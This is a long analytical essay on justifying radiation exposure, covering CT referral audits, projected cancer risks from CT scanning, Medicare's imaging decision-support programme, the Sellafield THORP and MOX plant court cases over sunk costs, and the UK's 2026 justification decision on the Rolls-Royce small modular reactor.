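Auditors usually measure how often doctors get this decision wrong by comparing a sample of referrals, the forms on which one doctor asks another for a scan, with a guideline. There have been few large audits. In the literature from 2010 onwards, *EU JUST CT survey results* (Foley, 2023) found only seven major European audits that were organised nationally and used data from several centres.

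Earlier audits mostly found that between 10% and 39% of CT scans were inappropriate. The 39% figure comes from Luxembourg. According to slides by Brkljacic, who led the later European project, 35% of Luxembourg's CT referrals lacked the clinical information needed to judge them. In 67% of the inappropriate cases, a different examination would have been right. A Swedish audit published in 2023 covered 13,075 referrals for CT and for magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), which uses no ionising radiation. It found that 37% of the CT scans were inappropriate.

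These audits used different methods, so the European Commission paid for one that applied the same method in seven countries. *Computed tomography referral guidelines adherence in Europe* (Singer, Saban and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of this audit, called EU-JUST-CT. The audit covered 6,734 referrals from 125 centres in Belgium, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Greece, Hungary and Slovenia. Each centre supplied every CT referral from one or two working days in 2022, for scans already performed. Two radiologists from a different region of the same country then scored each referral from 1 to 9, with 7 or more counting as appropriate. They used the ESR iGuide, a software version of the European Society of Radiology's guidelines that covers more than 2,300 clinical situations. If the two disagreed, one of the project's leaders decided.

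The auditors rated 75% of the scans they could score as appropriate. The share ranged from 58% in Greece to 86% in Denmark. About 8% scored as inappropriate, and 17% fell in a middle band, which the guideline uses for scans that are a second-best choice or whose balance of benefit and risk is unclear. Many scans in the middle band would probably pass ICRP's general test, because the patient was better off with the scan than with nothing. But they do badly on the European test for patients, because something better was available. In 89% of the cases that scored below 7, at least one auditor found a more suitable examination. MRI was the most common suggestion in four of the seven countries, although the better choice was sometimes an ordinary X-ray or a different CT scan.

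The 75% figure is also too high because it leaves out nearly a tenth of the referrals, which had too little clinical information for anyone to score. These made up 0.3% of referrals in Finland and 27% in Slovenia, although the guideline may not have covered some of the Slovenian cases. As Singer and colleagues point out, a radiologist who doesn't know what a scan is for cannot justify it. If the unscored referrals count as failures, the appropriate share falls to about 68% overall and to 45% in Greece.

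The scoring is fairly rough. Using the same guideline, two radiologists put the same referral in opposite categories 3% of the time in Estonia and Finland, but 14% of the time in Greece. They saw only the referral and not the rest of the patient's notes, which may have held a better reason for the scan. The guideline also didn't cover some reasons for a scan, including COVID-19 and the follow-up of some cancers. A difference of a few points between two countries therefore means little, but the gap between Greece and Denmark is probably too wide to be caused by the scoring.

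### Cancers from a year of scanning

Audits count unjustified scans but don't estimate the harm they do. *Projected Lifetime Cancer Risks From Current Computed Tomography Imaging* (Smith-Bindman, Chu and colleagues, 2025) estimated the harm from all CT scans in the United States in 2023, justified or not, which came to 93 million scans in about 62 million patients. The researchers took the settings of some 120,000 real scans from a registry of 143 hospitals and clinics, simulated the dose to 18 organs for each scan, and sorted the results into 418 groups by age, sex and type of scan. They then applied a standard risk model, based mainly on data from atomic bomb survivors, and scaled the results up to the whole country. They left out scans in the last year of life, about a tenth of the total, because those patients would not live long enough to develop a cancer from the radiation.

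The projected total is 102,700 future cancers (90% uncertainty limits 96,400 to 109,500), or about one for every 900 scans. If Americans kept having scans at the same rate and dose, CT would eventually account for about 5% of new US cancers each year. Children had 3% of the scans but account for 9% of the projected cancers. For a girl under one year old, the projected risk is 2% per scan.

The uncertainty limits look too narrow. When Smith-Bindman and colleagues changed the organ doses by 20% in either direction, the projection moved to 79,900 or 126,600, well outside the limits. Their model also divides the risk of solid tumours at low doses by about 1.5, and the divisor has a 90% range of 1.1 to 2.3. Using either end of that range would change the projected number of solid tumours by about a third. An error of that kind would shift the estimates for all 418 groups in the same direction,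 but the published limits are probably narrow because they treat the groups' errors as independent and let them cancel out. The limits also don't allow for the possibility that the linear model is wrong.

An earlier study had projected only 29,000 cancers from American scans in 2007. Growth in the use of CT cannot be the main reason for the increase, because the number of scans rose by 35% and the projection by about 250%. *Balancing patients' benefits and risks in computed tomography* (2025), by European radiologists, mistakenly attributes the increase mainly to this growth. Most of the difference must come from how Smith-Bindman and colleagues estimated doses. They worked from real scans and allowed for the 28% of examinations in which the machine scans the patient in several phases.

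ICRP's warning against multiplying tiny doses by huge populations doesn't apply to the projection, because CT doses aren't tiny. A routine abdominal scan gives the colon of a woman in her fifties about 25 milligrays. For children, there is also direct evidence of harm at such doses.

That evidence comes from EPI-CT, a study of 948,174 people in nine European countries who had a CT scan before the age of 22. *Risk of hematological malignancies from CT radiation exposure* (Bosch de Basea, Thierry-Chef and colleagues, 2023) compared the participants' rates of blood cancers, such as leukaemia and lymphoma, with the radiation dose to their bone marrow. Of the 876,771 people followed for at least two years after their first scan, 790 developed a blood cancer. The risk rose with the dose. It was about 1.5 times as high at 10 to 15 milligrays as below 5, and 2.7 times as high at 50 or more.

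The risk to any one child is still small. Bosch de Basea and colleagues estimated 17.7 extra cases a year per 100,000 people for every 100 milligrays. Children examined today receive an average of about 8 milligrays to the marrow. At the estimated rate, that dose would lead to 1.4 extra cases a year per 100,000 children, or one to two per 10,000 over 12 years.

Children who need scans differ from other children, which complicates the result. Doctors may have scanned some of them because of early symptoms of an undiagnosed cancer, which would make the scan look like the cause. Leaving out the first two years after a scan reduces this problem, but the estimated effect was strongest for doses received two to five years before diagnosis, which fits undiagnosed illness as well as it fits radiation. The effect was also twice as strong in Britain as in the other countries combined, although chance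 could explain that. It was stronger in children scanned after the age of ten than in those scanned before five, whereas in the American projection the risk per scan is highest in infancy. EPI-CT makes it hard to argue that CT doses are harmless to children, but the size of the risk is less certain.

### The missing benefit

The American projection drew two replies. McCollough and Millman (2025), in *CT scanning and questions about benefit versus risk*, object that the projection assumes rather than proves that CT causes cancer. They add that people who have scans are sicker than average, so many will die of something else before a radiation cancer could appear. Smith-Bindman and colleagues had allowed for this only partly, by excluding scans in the last year of life. In the second reply, Moghanaki and colleagues make a similar point about sick patients. Both groups also object that the projection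 leaves out the benefit of diagnosis.

The benefits can be large. In one trial of smokers and former smokers, low-dose CT screening cut deaths from lung cancer by 20% compared with chest X-rays. Moghanaki and colleagues cite an estimate that this screening saved about 12 lives for each death from a radiation-induced cancer, after counting the follow-up scans. Both sides disclosed commercial ties. Smith-Bindman co-founded a company that sells dose-tracking software, and McCollough's institution has a grant for unrelated research from Siemens Healthineers, a maker of CT scanners.

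The critics are right that the projection cannot show whether CT is justified, because it gives the harm from radiation (Y in ICRP's equation) without the benefit (V). But their own figures for the benefit come mostly from scans that doctors had good reason to order. McCollough and Millman report that when doctors followed conservative guidelines for scanning children's heads, 4% to 5% of the scans found something serious. They compare those 400 to 500 children per 10,000 with one possible brain cancer.

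This comparison counts only brain cancers. The American projection implies about 32 cancers of all kinds, over a lifetime, for every 10,000 head scans in children, and serious findings still outnumber these by about 14 to one. But if a doctor scanned children after mild bumps to the head, and the chance of a serious finding was only one in 1,000, the projected cancers would outnumber the findings by three to one. Even a large average benefit from CT does not help to justify those scans.

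The audits allow a rough estimate of the share of harm from scans that doctors should not have ordered. If the European rates held in the United States and the unjustified scans carried an average risk, the plainly inappropriate 8% would account for about 8,400 of the 102,700 projected cancers, and the full 25% would account for about 26,000. Better decisions would not prevent all of these cancers, since some of the patients needed a different CT scan.

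### Why the check on individual patients fails

In principle, two doctors consider every CT scan before it happens. But in the survey of 30 European countries, only 47% of responses said that a medical practitioner justified individual scans in advance, and only 13% said that doctors used referral guidelines daily.

Habit and ignorance are part of the trouble. Singer and colleagues list unfamiliarity with the guidelines among the main causes of inappropriate scans. In the 2000s, few doctors who ordered or performed X-ray examinations were familiar even with the units of radiation dose, and a doctor who doesn't know the dose can hardly weigh it. In Belgium, auditors approved 53% of the CT scans ordered by family doctors, compared with 80% of those ordered by specialists. Estonia, Finland and Hungary don't let family doctors order CT at all. That may help, but only 69% of the scans in Estonia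 were approved.

Money probably also affects which scans are approved. A clinic that earns a fee for each scan loses income whenever its radiologist refuses one, and Singer and colleagues suggest that private centres may approve scans to avoid losing patients. Auditors approved 72% of scans at public centres in Greece and 50% at private ones. The corresponding figures were 83% and 68% in Slovenia and 79% and 70% in Belgium, while Denmark and Finland had no significant gap. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of payment, because private centres may see more outpatients. In Greece, auditors approved a much lower share of outpatient scans at both public and private centres.

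Fear of litigation also leads doctors to order more scans. A doctor who decides against a scan can be sued if the patient turns out to have a tumour, but nobody can trace a tumour to an unnecessary scan that caused it 20 years earlier. Singer and colleagues see signs of this defensive medicine in the differences between specialties. They also mention shortages, which lead doctors to order the examination that is available instead of the best one. For example, a patient may have a CT today instead of waiting a month for a more suitable MRI.

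There is less evidence on patient demand. Eight countries in the European survey reported CT health screening outside any approved programme, so some healthy people are evidently having scans that no public body has recommended. Moghanaki and colleagues count reassurance among the benefits of CT. Reassurance is a real benefit, but almost any worried patient could claim it, so a doctor who accepts it as sufficient reason for a scan will refuse very few.

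The radiologist is supposed to catch these mistakes but has to rely on what the referring doctor wrote. That doctor knows the patient and wants the scan, much as the maker of a new product knows most about its benefit and wants permission to sell it.

### Medicare's attempt at enforcement

In 2014, the US Congress tried to force doctors to check that scans were justified by ordering a new programme for Medicare, the federal health insurance scheme that mainly covers people over 65. *Appropriate Use Criteria Program*, a web page of the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services, the agency in charge, describes the rules. A doctor ordering a CT, MRI or nuclear medicine scan for an outpatient or emergency patient would have to consult approved software at the time. The software compared the order with appropriate-use criteria, which are guidelines on when a scan is worth doing, and reported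 whether the order met them or that none applied.

The doctor could order the scan whatever the software advised. Medicare would refuse payment only if the claim lacked a record of the consultation. According to *Downstream clinical consequences of stress cardiovascular magnetic resonance*, a study of heart imaging, CMS would later identify up to 5% of doctors as outliers for poor ordering, and they might then need approval before ordering a scan. The ordering doctor had to consult the software, but whoever performed the scan usually filed the claim, so a radiology department could lose its fee because of somebody else's omission.

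Congress wanted the programme to begin in 2017. CMS started a voluntary period in July 2018 and a test period in January 2020, during which it paid claims whether or not they included the information. It extended the test because of the COVID-19 pandemic and postponed the penalties, first until at least 2023 and then indefinitely. On 1 January 2024 it suspended the programme and withdrew the regulations, and has set no date for a restart. In almost ten years, the programme never reached the stage at which CMS would refuse payment because a consultation was missing.

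CMS described the suspension as a pause for re-evaluation. Doctors' organisations had opposed the programme for years, and staff quoted in Texas Medical Association's *Medicare Sunsets Beleaguered Appropriate Use Criteria Program* called its requirements burdensome, costly and duplicative. The complaint carries more weight because the evidence that the consultations improved care was weak from the start. Medicare had tried similar software in a demonstration project between 2011 and 2013, but Congress passed the law before the evaluators reported in 2015 that they had found little or no effect. One likely reason is that the software did not cover about two-thirds of the orders it was meant to influence.

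### Trials of decision-support software

Studies that compared hospitals before and after they installed clinical decision support software had made it look impressive. *Clinical decision support for high-cost imaging* (Doyle, Abraham and colleagues, 2019) cites several in which likely inappropriate scans fell by 50% to 80%. It also cites a randomised trial with hypothetical patients, *Effect of clinical decision rules, patient cost and malpractice information*, as a sign that the software could greatly change how often doctors order head scans. But hospitals that install the software are often trying to reduce scanning in other ways at the same time, and doctors don't risk being sued when the patients are hypothetical.

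Randomised trials in real clinics have found much smaller effects. The table compares four of these trials. One is Doyle and colleagues' own, and another appears in *Beyond Imaging Overuse*, a review of research on appropriate imaging. The third is MIDAS, a German trial from 2025 summarised in Radiology Business' *Clinical decision support fails to reduce inappropriate imaging requests*. The last, *Impact of Clinical Decision Support on Radiography for Acute Ankle Injuries*, concerns ordinary X-rays.

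| Trial | Setting | Effect on appropriateness | Effect on number of scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doyle and colleagues | 3,511 clinicians in Wisconsin, one year | 6% fewer orders of the kind that triggers a warning | No significant change |
| Trial in *Beyond Imaging Overuse* | CT and MRI orders | Appropriate share rose from 77.0% to 80.1% | No significant change |
| MIDAS | 26 departments in three German university hospitals | No significant effect | No notable change |
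| Ankle injuries | One urgent care centre | Clinicians followed the rule more often | More ankle X-rays |

In the Wisconsin trial, half of the clinicians saw a warning whenever they ordered a scan that scored below 7 and had a better alternative. Over the year, each of these clinicians placed about 16 such orders instead of 17. CT orders of this kind fell by 9%. The total number of expensive scans barely changed, partly because 69% of the warnings offered another expensive scan as an alternative. Such a substitution may still help radiation protection, since replacing a CT with an MRI removes the dose.

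The software also depends on clinicians describing the patient honestly. A head scan for "headache" scored 3, but the same scan for "thunderclap headache" scored 9, so a clinician could avoid the warning by choosing a different entry from a menu. Doyle and colleagues found no sign that clinicians did this, although they call their test for it limited. In Wisconsin, clinicians could ignore the warning without penalty. They would probably be more tempted to choose a higher-scoring entry if a low score could mean losing a payment or a scan.

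The German researchers expected to install the software in two months, but it took 26 (Kroencke, Dijk and colleagues, 2025, *Challenges and insights from implementing clinical decision support systems for radiologic imaging*). At one of the original four hospitals, doctors could type their reasons in their own words, and the software could score only 16% of the requests, so the researchers dropped that hospital from the trial. In the other three, few doctors changed a request after the software rated it inappropriate, and a few switched to a worse one. Every department chose to stop using the software when the trial ended, according to Morton in *CDSS fails to reduce inappropriate imaging orders*.

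In the ankle trial, clinicians with the software followed the rule for ordering X-rays more closely but also ordered more X-rays. Compliance alone can therefore be a misleading measure, because by that measure the trial would have looked like a success.

In Wisconsin, the original order stood unless the clinician changed it. The warning gave clinicians better information, but they still decided alone and had the same reasons to order the scan. Doyle and colleagues suggest stronger versions, such as software that selects the best-scoring alternative by default, review by a supervisor, or publication of each doctor's ordering record. Medicare's plan to make outliers seek approval would have gone further, because someone other than the ordering doctor would have decided whether the scan was justified. CMS suspended the programme before publishing a method for identifying outliers.

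## The Sellafield reprocessing and fuel plants in court

The owner of a nuclear plant may spend hundreds of millions of pounds on it before a government decides whether it is justified. Refusing the plant at that point wastes far more than refusing one patient a CT scan, since the scanner wasn't built for that patient alone. Britain twice let plants be built at Sellafield, a nuclear site on the coast of north-west England, before deciding whether they were justified, and campaigners went to court both times.

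Both plants belonged to British Nuclear Fuels (BNFL), which the British government wholly owned. The Thermal Oxide Reprocessing Plant (THORP) took spent fuel from reactors and separated the reusable uranium and plutonium from the waste. The mixed oxide (MOX) plant was to combine recovered plutonium with uranium to make new fuel. BNFL planned to sell this fuel abroad because no British reactor used it.

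### THORP in the High Court

THORP went through a public inquiry in 1977, and BNFL finished building it in 1992. The company then needed new permits to discharge radioactive waste into the sea and air. Ministers granted them in December 1993 without a further inquiry, and Greenpeace and Lancashire County Council asked the High Court to overturn the decision. In a judicial review like this one, the judge considers whether officials acted lawfully and rationally, and leaves the merits of the plant to them.

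The legal dispute was about whether anyone had to justify this particular plant. The Independent's *Law Report* (1994) summarises Mr Justice Potts's judgment of 4 March 1994. The British act on radioactive discharges did not itself require a finding of net benefit, and ministers had concluded that justification was irrelevant to the permits. But a 1980 European directive required "every activity resulting in an exposure to ionising radiation" to be justified by its advantages. Potts held that this requirement applied to particular practices, that the act had to be read in line with it, and that the 1977 inquiry had not justified reprocessing at Sellafield. Ministers therefore had a legal duty to justify the discharges.

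Greenpeace still lost, because ministers had weighed the benefits and harms anyway. Nuclear Monitor (1994), a newsletter critical of the industry, credits this to a second public consultation. The first, in 1992, had dealt only with keeping discharges as low as reasonably achievable. Greenpeace objected that this was not enough, and in 1993 the government consulted again on wider issues, including justification. Potts found that ministers had considered THORP's contracts and viability and could reasonably see a good economic case for going ahead. They had also considered storing the spent fuel dry instead of reprocessing it, and decided it was not a true alternative. On health, he accepted that keeping within national and international limits would protect the public from unacceptable risks.

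The ruling established that a British government could not skip the first principle of radiation protection and rely on the other two, but it did much less to ensure that the government applied the principle well. Potts remarked that a minister sensitive to the scale of public concern might have been expected to order an inquiry, but the law left that choice to the minister. The economic case Potts reviewed was for opening a complex that had already cost £2.8 billion.

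Opening THORP would also make the decision much harder to reverse. The Independent's *Last legal attempt to block Thorp fails* reported that BNFL would probably cut up its first consignment of spent fuel by the end of the month. After that, the complex would be contaminated and very expensive to decommission.

### Building the MOX plant before the decision

BNFL got planning permission for the MOX plant from the local council in February 1994 and finished building it in 1996, at a cost of about £300 million. It did not send the Environment Agency the information needed to judge whether making MOX fuel was justified until January 1997. Further capital spending brought the plant's total cost to about £470 million by 2001.

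These dates come from a document that the United Kingdom (2001) submitted to the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, where Ireland was trying to stop the plant. According to the same document, discharges to the air were expected to give the most exposed people in Britain 0.002 microsieverts of radiation a year, about a tenth of the most they would get from two smoke detectors at home. Discharges to the sea were expected to add far less.

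Because the radiation exposure was so small, the decision depended almost entirely on the benefits. In 1998 the Environment Agency found a net economic benefit and judged the other considerations broadly neutral. Supporters also pointed to up to 480 jobs in an area of high unemployment, and argued that MOX pellets would be less attractive to terrorists than the plutonium powder from which BNFL made them. Opponents replied that shipping plutonium fuel around the world would make theft and attack more likely.

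The government took until October 2001 to decide. It held five public consultations and commissioned two reports from consultants. In 1999 it emerged that workers at BNFL's smaller demonstration plant had falsified quality checks on fuel, some of it for a Japanese customer, and BNFL had to revise its business case.

Outsiders could not check the figures behind the decision. In a separate arbitration, Ireland (2002) complained that the published versions of the consultants' reports left out sales prices, sales volumes, the plant's capacity and lifespan, and whether BNFL had any firm contracts. The British government replied that publishing this information would damage BNFL commercially. The secrecy prevented the public from testing the main argument for the plant, though companies often have good reason to keep prices secret. The government also owned BNFL, so it had a direct financial interest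 in the project it was judging.

### The balance with and without construction costs

Ministers relied on the second report, by the consultants Arthur D. Little. Nuclear Engineering International's *The cost of MOX* sets out the report's calculation, which uses net present values, meaning future income minus future costs, with later years discounted. The consultants' best estimate was that running the plant would be worth £199 million. Allowing for six risks reduced this to £159 million. Cancelling the plant would cost £58 million, mainly because BNFL could not fulfil supply contracts it had already signed. Going ahead was therefore worth £216 million more than cancelling, and the consultants put the chance of a positive result at 97%.

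None of these figures includes the £470 million that BNFL had already spent, a sunk cost that no decision could recover. The table shows how much excluding it changes the result.

| £ million | Construction cost not counted | Construction cost counted |
|---|---|---|
| Value of running the plant | 159 | 159 |
| Cancellation cost avoided | 58 | 58 |
| Construction cost | 0 | −470 |
| Balance (adjusted for rounding) | 216 | −254 |

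The plant passes by a wide margin under the first calculation but fails by a wider one under the second. It would still have failed by £84 million if the government had counted only the £300 million spent by 1996. Mixing past spending with discounted future income is crude, but adding interest on the past spending would only increase the loss.

The balance improves by £1 for every £1 the owner spends before asking permission. Suppose the plant costs £470 million to build and opening it is worth £216 million, whenever the government decides. If the government decides before construction starts, the project fails by £254 million. It breaks even once BNFL has spent £254 million, a little over half the cost, and passes from then on. The plant and its radiation doses are the same throughout. The same arithmetic applies to money a developer has already spent on training an AI model when it considers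 releasing the model.

The £58 million cancellation cost further increases the reward for early commitment. By signing contracts that depended on the plant, BNFL made refusal more expensive, and the consultants properly counted the avoided expense as a benefit of approval. Before BNFL had signed or built anything, that benefit would not have existed, and the balance would have been £159 million minus £470 million, a loss of £311 million.

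### What the courts decided

Ministers approved the manufacture of MOX fuel on 3 October 2001, and two days later Friends of the Earth and Greenpeace sued. A 1996 directive, which had by then replaced the one in the THORP case, required governments to justify new "classes or types of practice" before first adopting or approving them, by weighing their economic, social or other benefits against the harm to health. The campaigners argued that governments must count the cost of setting up a practice when they calculate its economic benefit. Otherwise, an applicant could improve its chances by waiting until it had spent most of the money.

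Mr Justice Collins rejected this argument in the High Court on 15 November. According to Estates Gazette's law report, *R (on the application of Friends of the Earth and another)*, he held that standard economic practice and Treasury guidelines required ministers to ignore the sunk costs. He found that the law required a company to apply before the practice began but set no other rule on timing. Nobody had shown that BNFL acted in bad faith, so he would not hold its timing against it. Friends of the Earth called the ruling "crazy economics", according to The Irish Times' *Environmentalists lose Sellafield case*.

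The economic reasoning was sound, given the choice ministers faced in 2001, because BNFL could not recover the £470 million construction cost by leaving the plant idle. If the forecast was right, refusing permission would have cost the country a further £216 million and reduced the dose to its most exposed residents by 0.002 microsieverts a year. Counting the construction cost at that stage would have punished BNFL at the taxpayer's expense.

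But that reasoning does not deal with the campaigners' complaint about timing. The European Commission's comments on the directive advised governments to decide as early as possible "to reduce the influence of the already incurred costs". Collins inferred that the Commission expected governments to leave sunk costs out. That is a fair reading, but the advice also shows why the Commission wanted an early decision, and it set no deadline. Building a plant exposes nobody to radiation, so a company could finish construction and still be applying "in advance". *Regina (Friends of the Earth Ltd and Greenpeace Ltd)*, a note on the High Court case, records that the legislation provided no way to challenge a plant before its construction. The campaigners had no case until BNFL applied, and by then the most expensive part of the project no longer counted.

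The campaigners did better in the Court of Appeal, which ruled on 7 December. Their second argument was that the directive applied to types of practice, so approval would cover MOX manufacture in general. Another company might then build a plant under the same approval without anyone having counted the capital cost. The ministers replied that the directive gave them wide discretion over which benefits and costs to include, and BNFL replied that its plant would be the only one in the country.

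The appeal judges held that capital costs are normally part of the cost of a new practice, and that a government cannot ignore them when it considers unbuilt plants. But Estates Gazette reported that they thought it absurd to count money already spent on the only plant under consideration for the sake of hypothetical future ones. The approval stood. Greenpeace UK's *Green groups win "partial victory" at Sellafield appeal* (2001) reported that the court refused to make the campaigners pay the other side's legal costs, both because it had corrected an error of law and because of the public health interest.

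The appeal judgment brought the British test closer to ICRP's equation, which counts production costs. But a company with a single plant still had an advantage if it built first, and most large nuclear projects in a country the size of Britain involve a single plant. BNFL began introducing plutonium into the MOX plant on 20 December 2001, less than two weeks after the judgment. The regulations that gave justification decisions their own procedure in Britain came in 2004, too late for either Sellafield plant.

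### The forecast and the outcome

The plant produced far less fuel than planned. BNFL had designed it to make 120 tonnes a year, and the consultants expected it to reach its target capacity within five years. An internal government review, *Sellafield MOX Plant – Lessons Learned Review* (2012), gives its total output as 13.8 tonnes, or about six weeks' production at the planned rate. In its best year, 2009/10, it made 4.8 tonnes. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Closure of Sellafield MOX Plant Announced* (2011) lists only two power stations that received fuel, Beznau in Switzerland and Grohnde in Germany.

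The Nuclear Decommissioning Authority, the public body that had taken over the plant in 2005, announced on 3 August 2011 that the plant would close. *NDA Statement on future of the Sellafield Mox Plant* (2011) cited the effect of that year's earthquake on the Japanese nuclear industry, which was to have supplied much of the plant's business. No consultant could have predicted the earthquake in 2001. But by 2011 the plant had been producing very little for nine years, so the earthquake explains the date of the closure better than the plant's failure.

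| | Plan or forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Annual output | 120 tonnes | 4.8 tonnes in the best year |
| Capital cost up to early 2002 | £280 million, approved in 1993 | £484 million |
| Financial result over the plant's life | Gain of £400 million in BNFL's original plan | Loss of about £1.4 billion, plus £0.8 billion for decommissioning |

The full loss of about £2.2 billion overstates the cost of the 2001 decision. BNFL had spent much of the money before then, and the officials who wrote the review noted that Britain would have faced substantial costs for dealing with the plutonium even without the plant. A fairer comparison starts in 2002. Running the plant lost £626 million over the next seven years, according to government figures reported by Nuclear Engineering International, while the consultants estimated that cancelling it would have cost £58 million. Approval therefore left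 taxpayers roughly £570 million worse off by about 2009, before discounting and excluding the cost of cleaning up the plant, which is now contaminated with plutonium.

This outcome does not prove that the courts were wrong about sunk costs, because with an accurate forecast the plant would have failed the test in 2001 even with construction costs excluded. Excluding the £470 million let the plant pass on the consultants' figures, but those figures were far too high. The judges decided only that ministers could lawfully rely on the forecast, and did not endorse it.

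One bad result also cannot show that a 97% chance of success was the wrong estimate, since events with a 3% chance do happen. The consultants' method is more troubling, because their six downside scenarios together reduced the expected value by only £40 million, and they thought it reasonable to expect full capacity once the plant had got through a difficult start. The 97% came from a model in which the plant more or less worked, so it mostly left out the chance that the plant would hardly work at all.

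There were reasons to take that chance seriously. BNFL had originally assumed that it would acquire Siemens, including its expertise in MOX. When the acquisition fell through, BNFL went ahead with its own limited experience, and the 2012 review blames the resulting gaps for a plant that was not fit for purpose. Ireland warned in March 2002 that the automated controls were untried and that powder-based processes tend to be unreliable, especially when a factory makes small batches to different recipes. But companies elsewhere in Europe were already making MOX fuel, and BNFL's demonstration plant had made it on a small scale. That experience made it reasonable to believe that the process worked, but gave much less support for such confidence in this factory.

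An earlier decision might not have stopped the project either. An official who accepted BNFL's original plan would have expected a gain of £400 million and approved it. But most of the £470 million was still unspent in 1993, so the government could have acted on any doubts cheaply. It could have commissioned an independent forecast, or waited to see whether BNFL acquired the expertise it needed.

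Building first also turned out badly for BNFL. The company waited five years for permission after finishing the plant, and the British government told the tribunal in 2001 that the delay had already led the plant's first customer to move a substantial part of its order to a competitor. The officials who reviewed the failure blamed the sequence of BNFL's actions, although an opponent of regulation could blame the justification process. The officials recommended that the owner of any future plant obtain a justification decision before building it or signing contracts with customers.

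## The United Kingdom's decision on the Rolls-Royce small reactor

Britain now uses the Justification of Practices Involving Ionising Radiation Regulations 2004 to decide whether a new use of radiation is worth its risks. In 2026 the government approved a small nuclear reactor from Rolls-Royce under them. Unlike the Sellafield plants, this reactor did not exist yet, so ministers could have refused it without wasting a finished building. But they had to judge it before its design was finished or its price was known.

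### How the 2004 regulations work

The UK government's *The Secretary of State’s decision as Justifying Authority on the Regulatory Justification* records the Rolls-Royce decision and describes the procedure. Nobody in the UK may introduce a new class or type of practice until the justifying authority has found it justified. A class is new if nobody carried out a practice of that kind in the country before 6 February 2018 and no earlier decision covers it. Anyone may apply for a decision. Since 2020, the justifying authority for nuclear power has been the Secretary of State for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs (Defra). A different department handles energy policy, so the minister who promotes nuclear power does not decide whether it is justified, although both ministers answer to the same prime minister.

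Eight public bodies advise the authority as statutory consultees, including the Environment Agency, the UK Health Security Agency and the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which licenses nuclear sites. An approval takes effect only after both Houses of Parliament agree to regulations confirming it. It then covers the whole UK, including Scotland, where the devolved government opposes new nuclear power stations and has its own planning system.

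The AP1000, the UK Advanced Boiling Water Reactor and the European Pressurised Reactor, which is now under construction at Hinkley Point C and Sizewell C, had all passed before Rolls-Royce applied. Each needed its own decision because, as *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025) describes, the energy secretary ruled in 2009 that four designs then on offer were so different that a single decision was unlikely to cover them. Official guidance advises applicants that it is in their interest to apply early, before they have spent much, but does not require them to, so avoiding a repeat of the MOX plant still depends partly on the applicant.

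### From application to law

The Nuclear Industry Association, a trade body, applied for justification of the Rolls-Royce reactor in July 2024. It often applies on behalf of designers, and had also done so for the AP1000 and the boiling water reactor, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Rolls-Royce SMR gains justification*. The Rolls-Royce design is a pressurised water reactor, the most widely used type in the world. At 470 megawatts it is large for a "small modular reactor", since most others in development produce 300 or less. "Modular" refers to the plan to make much of the plant in factories and assemble it on site.

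Defra consulted the public from 6 October to 1 December 2025. It asked whether the reactor belonged to a new class, whether the proposed definition of that class was suitable, and whether the application contained enough information for an assessment. It did not ask whether the benefits outweighed the harm. It received 50 responses, 40 of them from individuals. Just over half agreed that the class was new, and 70% thought the information was sufficient.

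Defra had said that it expected to hold a second consultation, on its proposed decision, which would have given the public its first chance to comment on the government's own weighing of benefit and harm. The regulations did not require this consultation, and Defra dropped it, saying that the evidence showed "a clear balance of benefits over detriments" and that another round would waste public money. But a second consultation would have tested the strength of that evidence. Judging by the first, it might have attracted few responses, though one well-informed objection can be more useful than many answers about definitions.

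According to the UK government's *Nuclear justification approved for Rolls-Royce Small Modular Reactor* (2026), the environment secretary, Emma Reynolds, approved power generation with low-enriched uranium dioxide fuel in the light water reactor "currently known as the RR SMR". Defra published her decision on 13 March 2026. She found no reason to limit how many units could share a site.

By then, other parts of the government had committed to the project. A public research agency awarded a grant of up to £210 million in 2021. Great British Energy – Nuclear, a state-owned company, chose Rolls-Royce as its preferred bidder after a two-year competition, and in November 2025 ministers named Wylfa in north Wales as the expected site. Reversing these commitments would have been much easier than abandoning BNFL's finished MOX plant, because the parties had not yet signed the final contract. But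 a refusal in March 2026 would still have undone years of government policy.

Defra put the draft regulations before Parliament in early June, according to UK Parliament's official timeline, *Justification Decision (Generation of Power by the RR SMR) Regulations 2026* (2026). Both Houses debated them on 7 July, and the procedure ended on 13 July, two years after the application. Only three people spoke in the House of Lords committee, all in favour, according to the transcript in Westminster Brief's *Justification Decision (Generation of Power by the RR SMR) Regulations 2026* (2026).

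### What went into the balance

The government set out its evidence under headings that correspond roughly to the terms of ICRP's equation, but it did not add them up.

| Item | Evidence in the decision | Government's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon | Nuclear power emits 5.1 to 6.4 grams of CO2 equivalent per kilowatt-hour over its life cycle | A major benefit |
| Electricity supply | Up to 1.5 gigawatts from the first project, starting in the mid-2030s | Dependable, and a complement to wind and solar |
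| Jobs | Up to 3,000 on site at the peak of construction | A significant benefit |
| Price of electricity | Impossible to determine precisely at this stage | Later value-for-money checks will protect the public |
| Dose to the public | Below 0.3 mSv a year for the most exposed people | Very limited detriment |
| Dose to workers | 10 mSv a year on average, as an upper design value | Very limited detriment |
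| Severe accident | Tens of billions of pounds for a large accident in the UK | Low risk |
| Spent fuel | About ten tonnes every 18 months, with no permanent repository yet | Small and acceptable detriment |

The 3,000 jobs are a doubtful benefit, because a construction worker's wages are part of the cost of the plant. They count as a benefit to society only to the extent that the worker would otherwise have earned less or done less useful work. The other benefits are real, but the government did not put a monetary value on them.

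### Using the limit as the estimate

The 0.3 mSv figure is a dose constraint, a ceiling that British regulators use when they plan for a new nuclear facility. It is less than a third of the legal limit for the public. At ICRP's 5.7% per sievert, someone who received the full amount would run an added risk of about 1 in 58,000 for each year of exposure. Rolls-Royce's initial assessments put the dose below the constraint, but the application used the constraint as the estimate. For workers, the application similarly used 10 mSv, which is half their legal limit, and the government expects actual doses to be no higher than those at existing plants.

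This reasoning is circular, since the dose will be below 0.3 mSv only because regulators will not permit anything higher. A badly designed reactor would receive the same estimate as a good one, so it cannot help a minister tell them apart.

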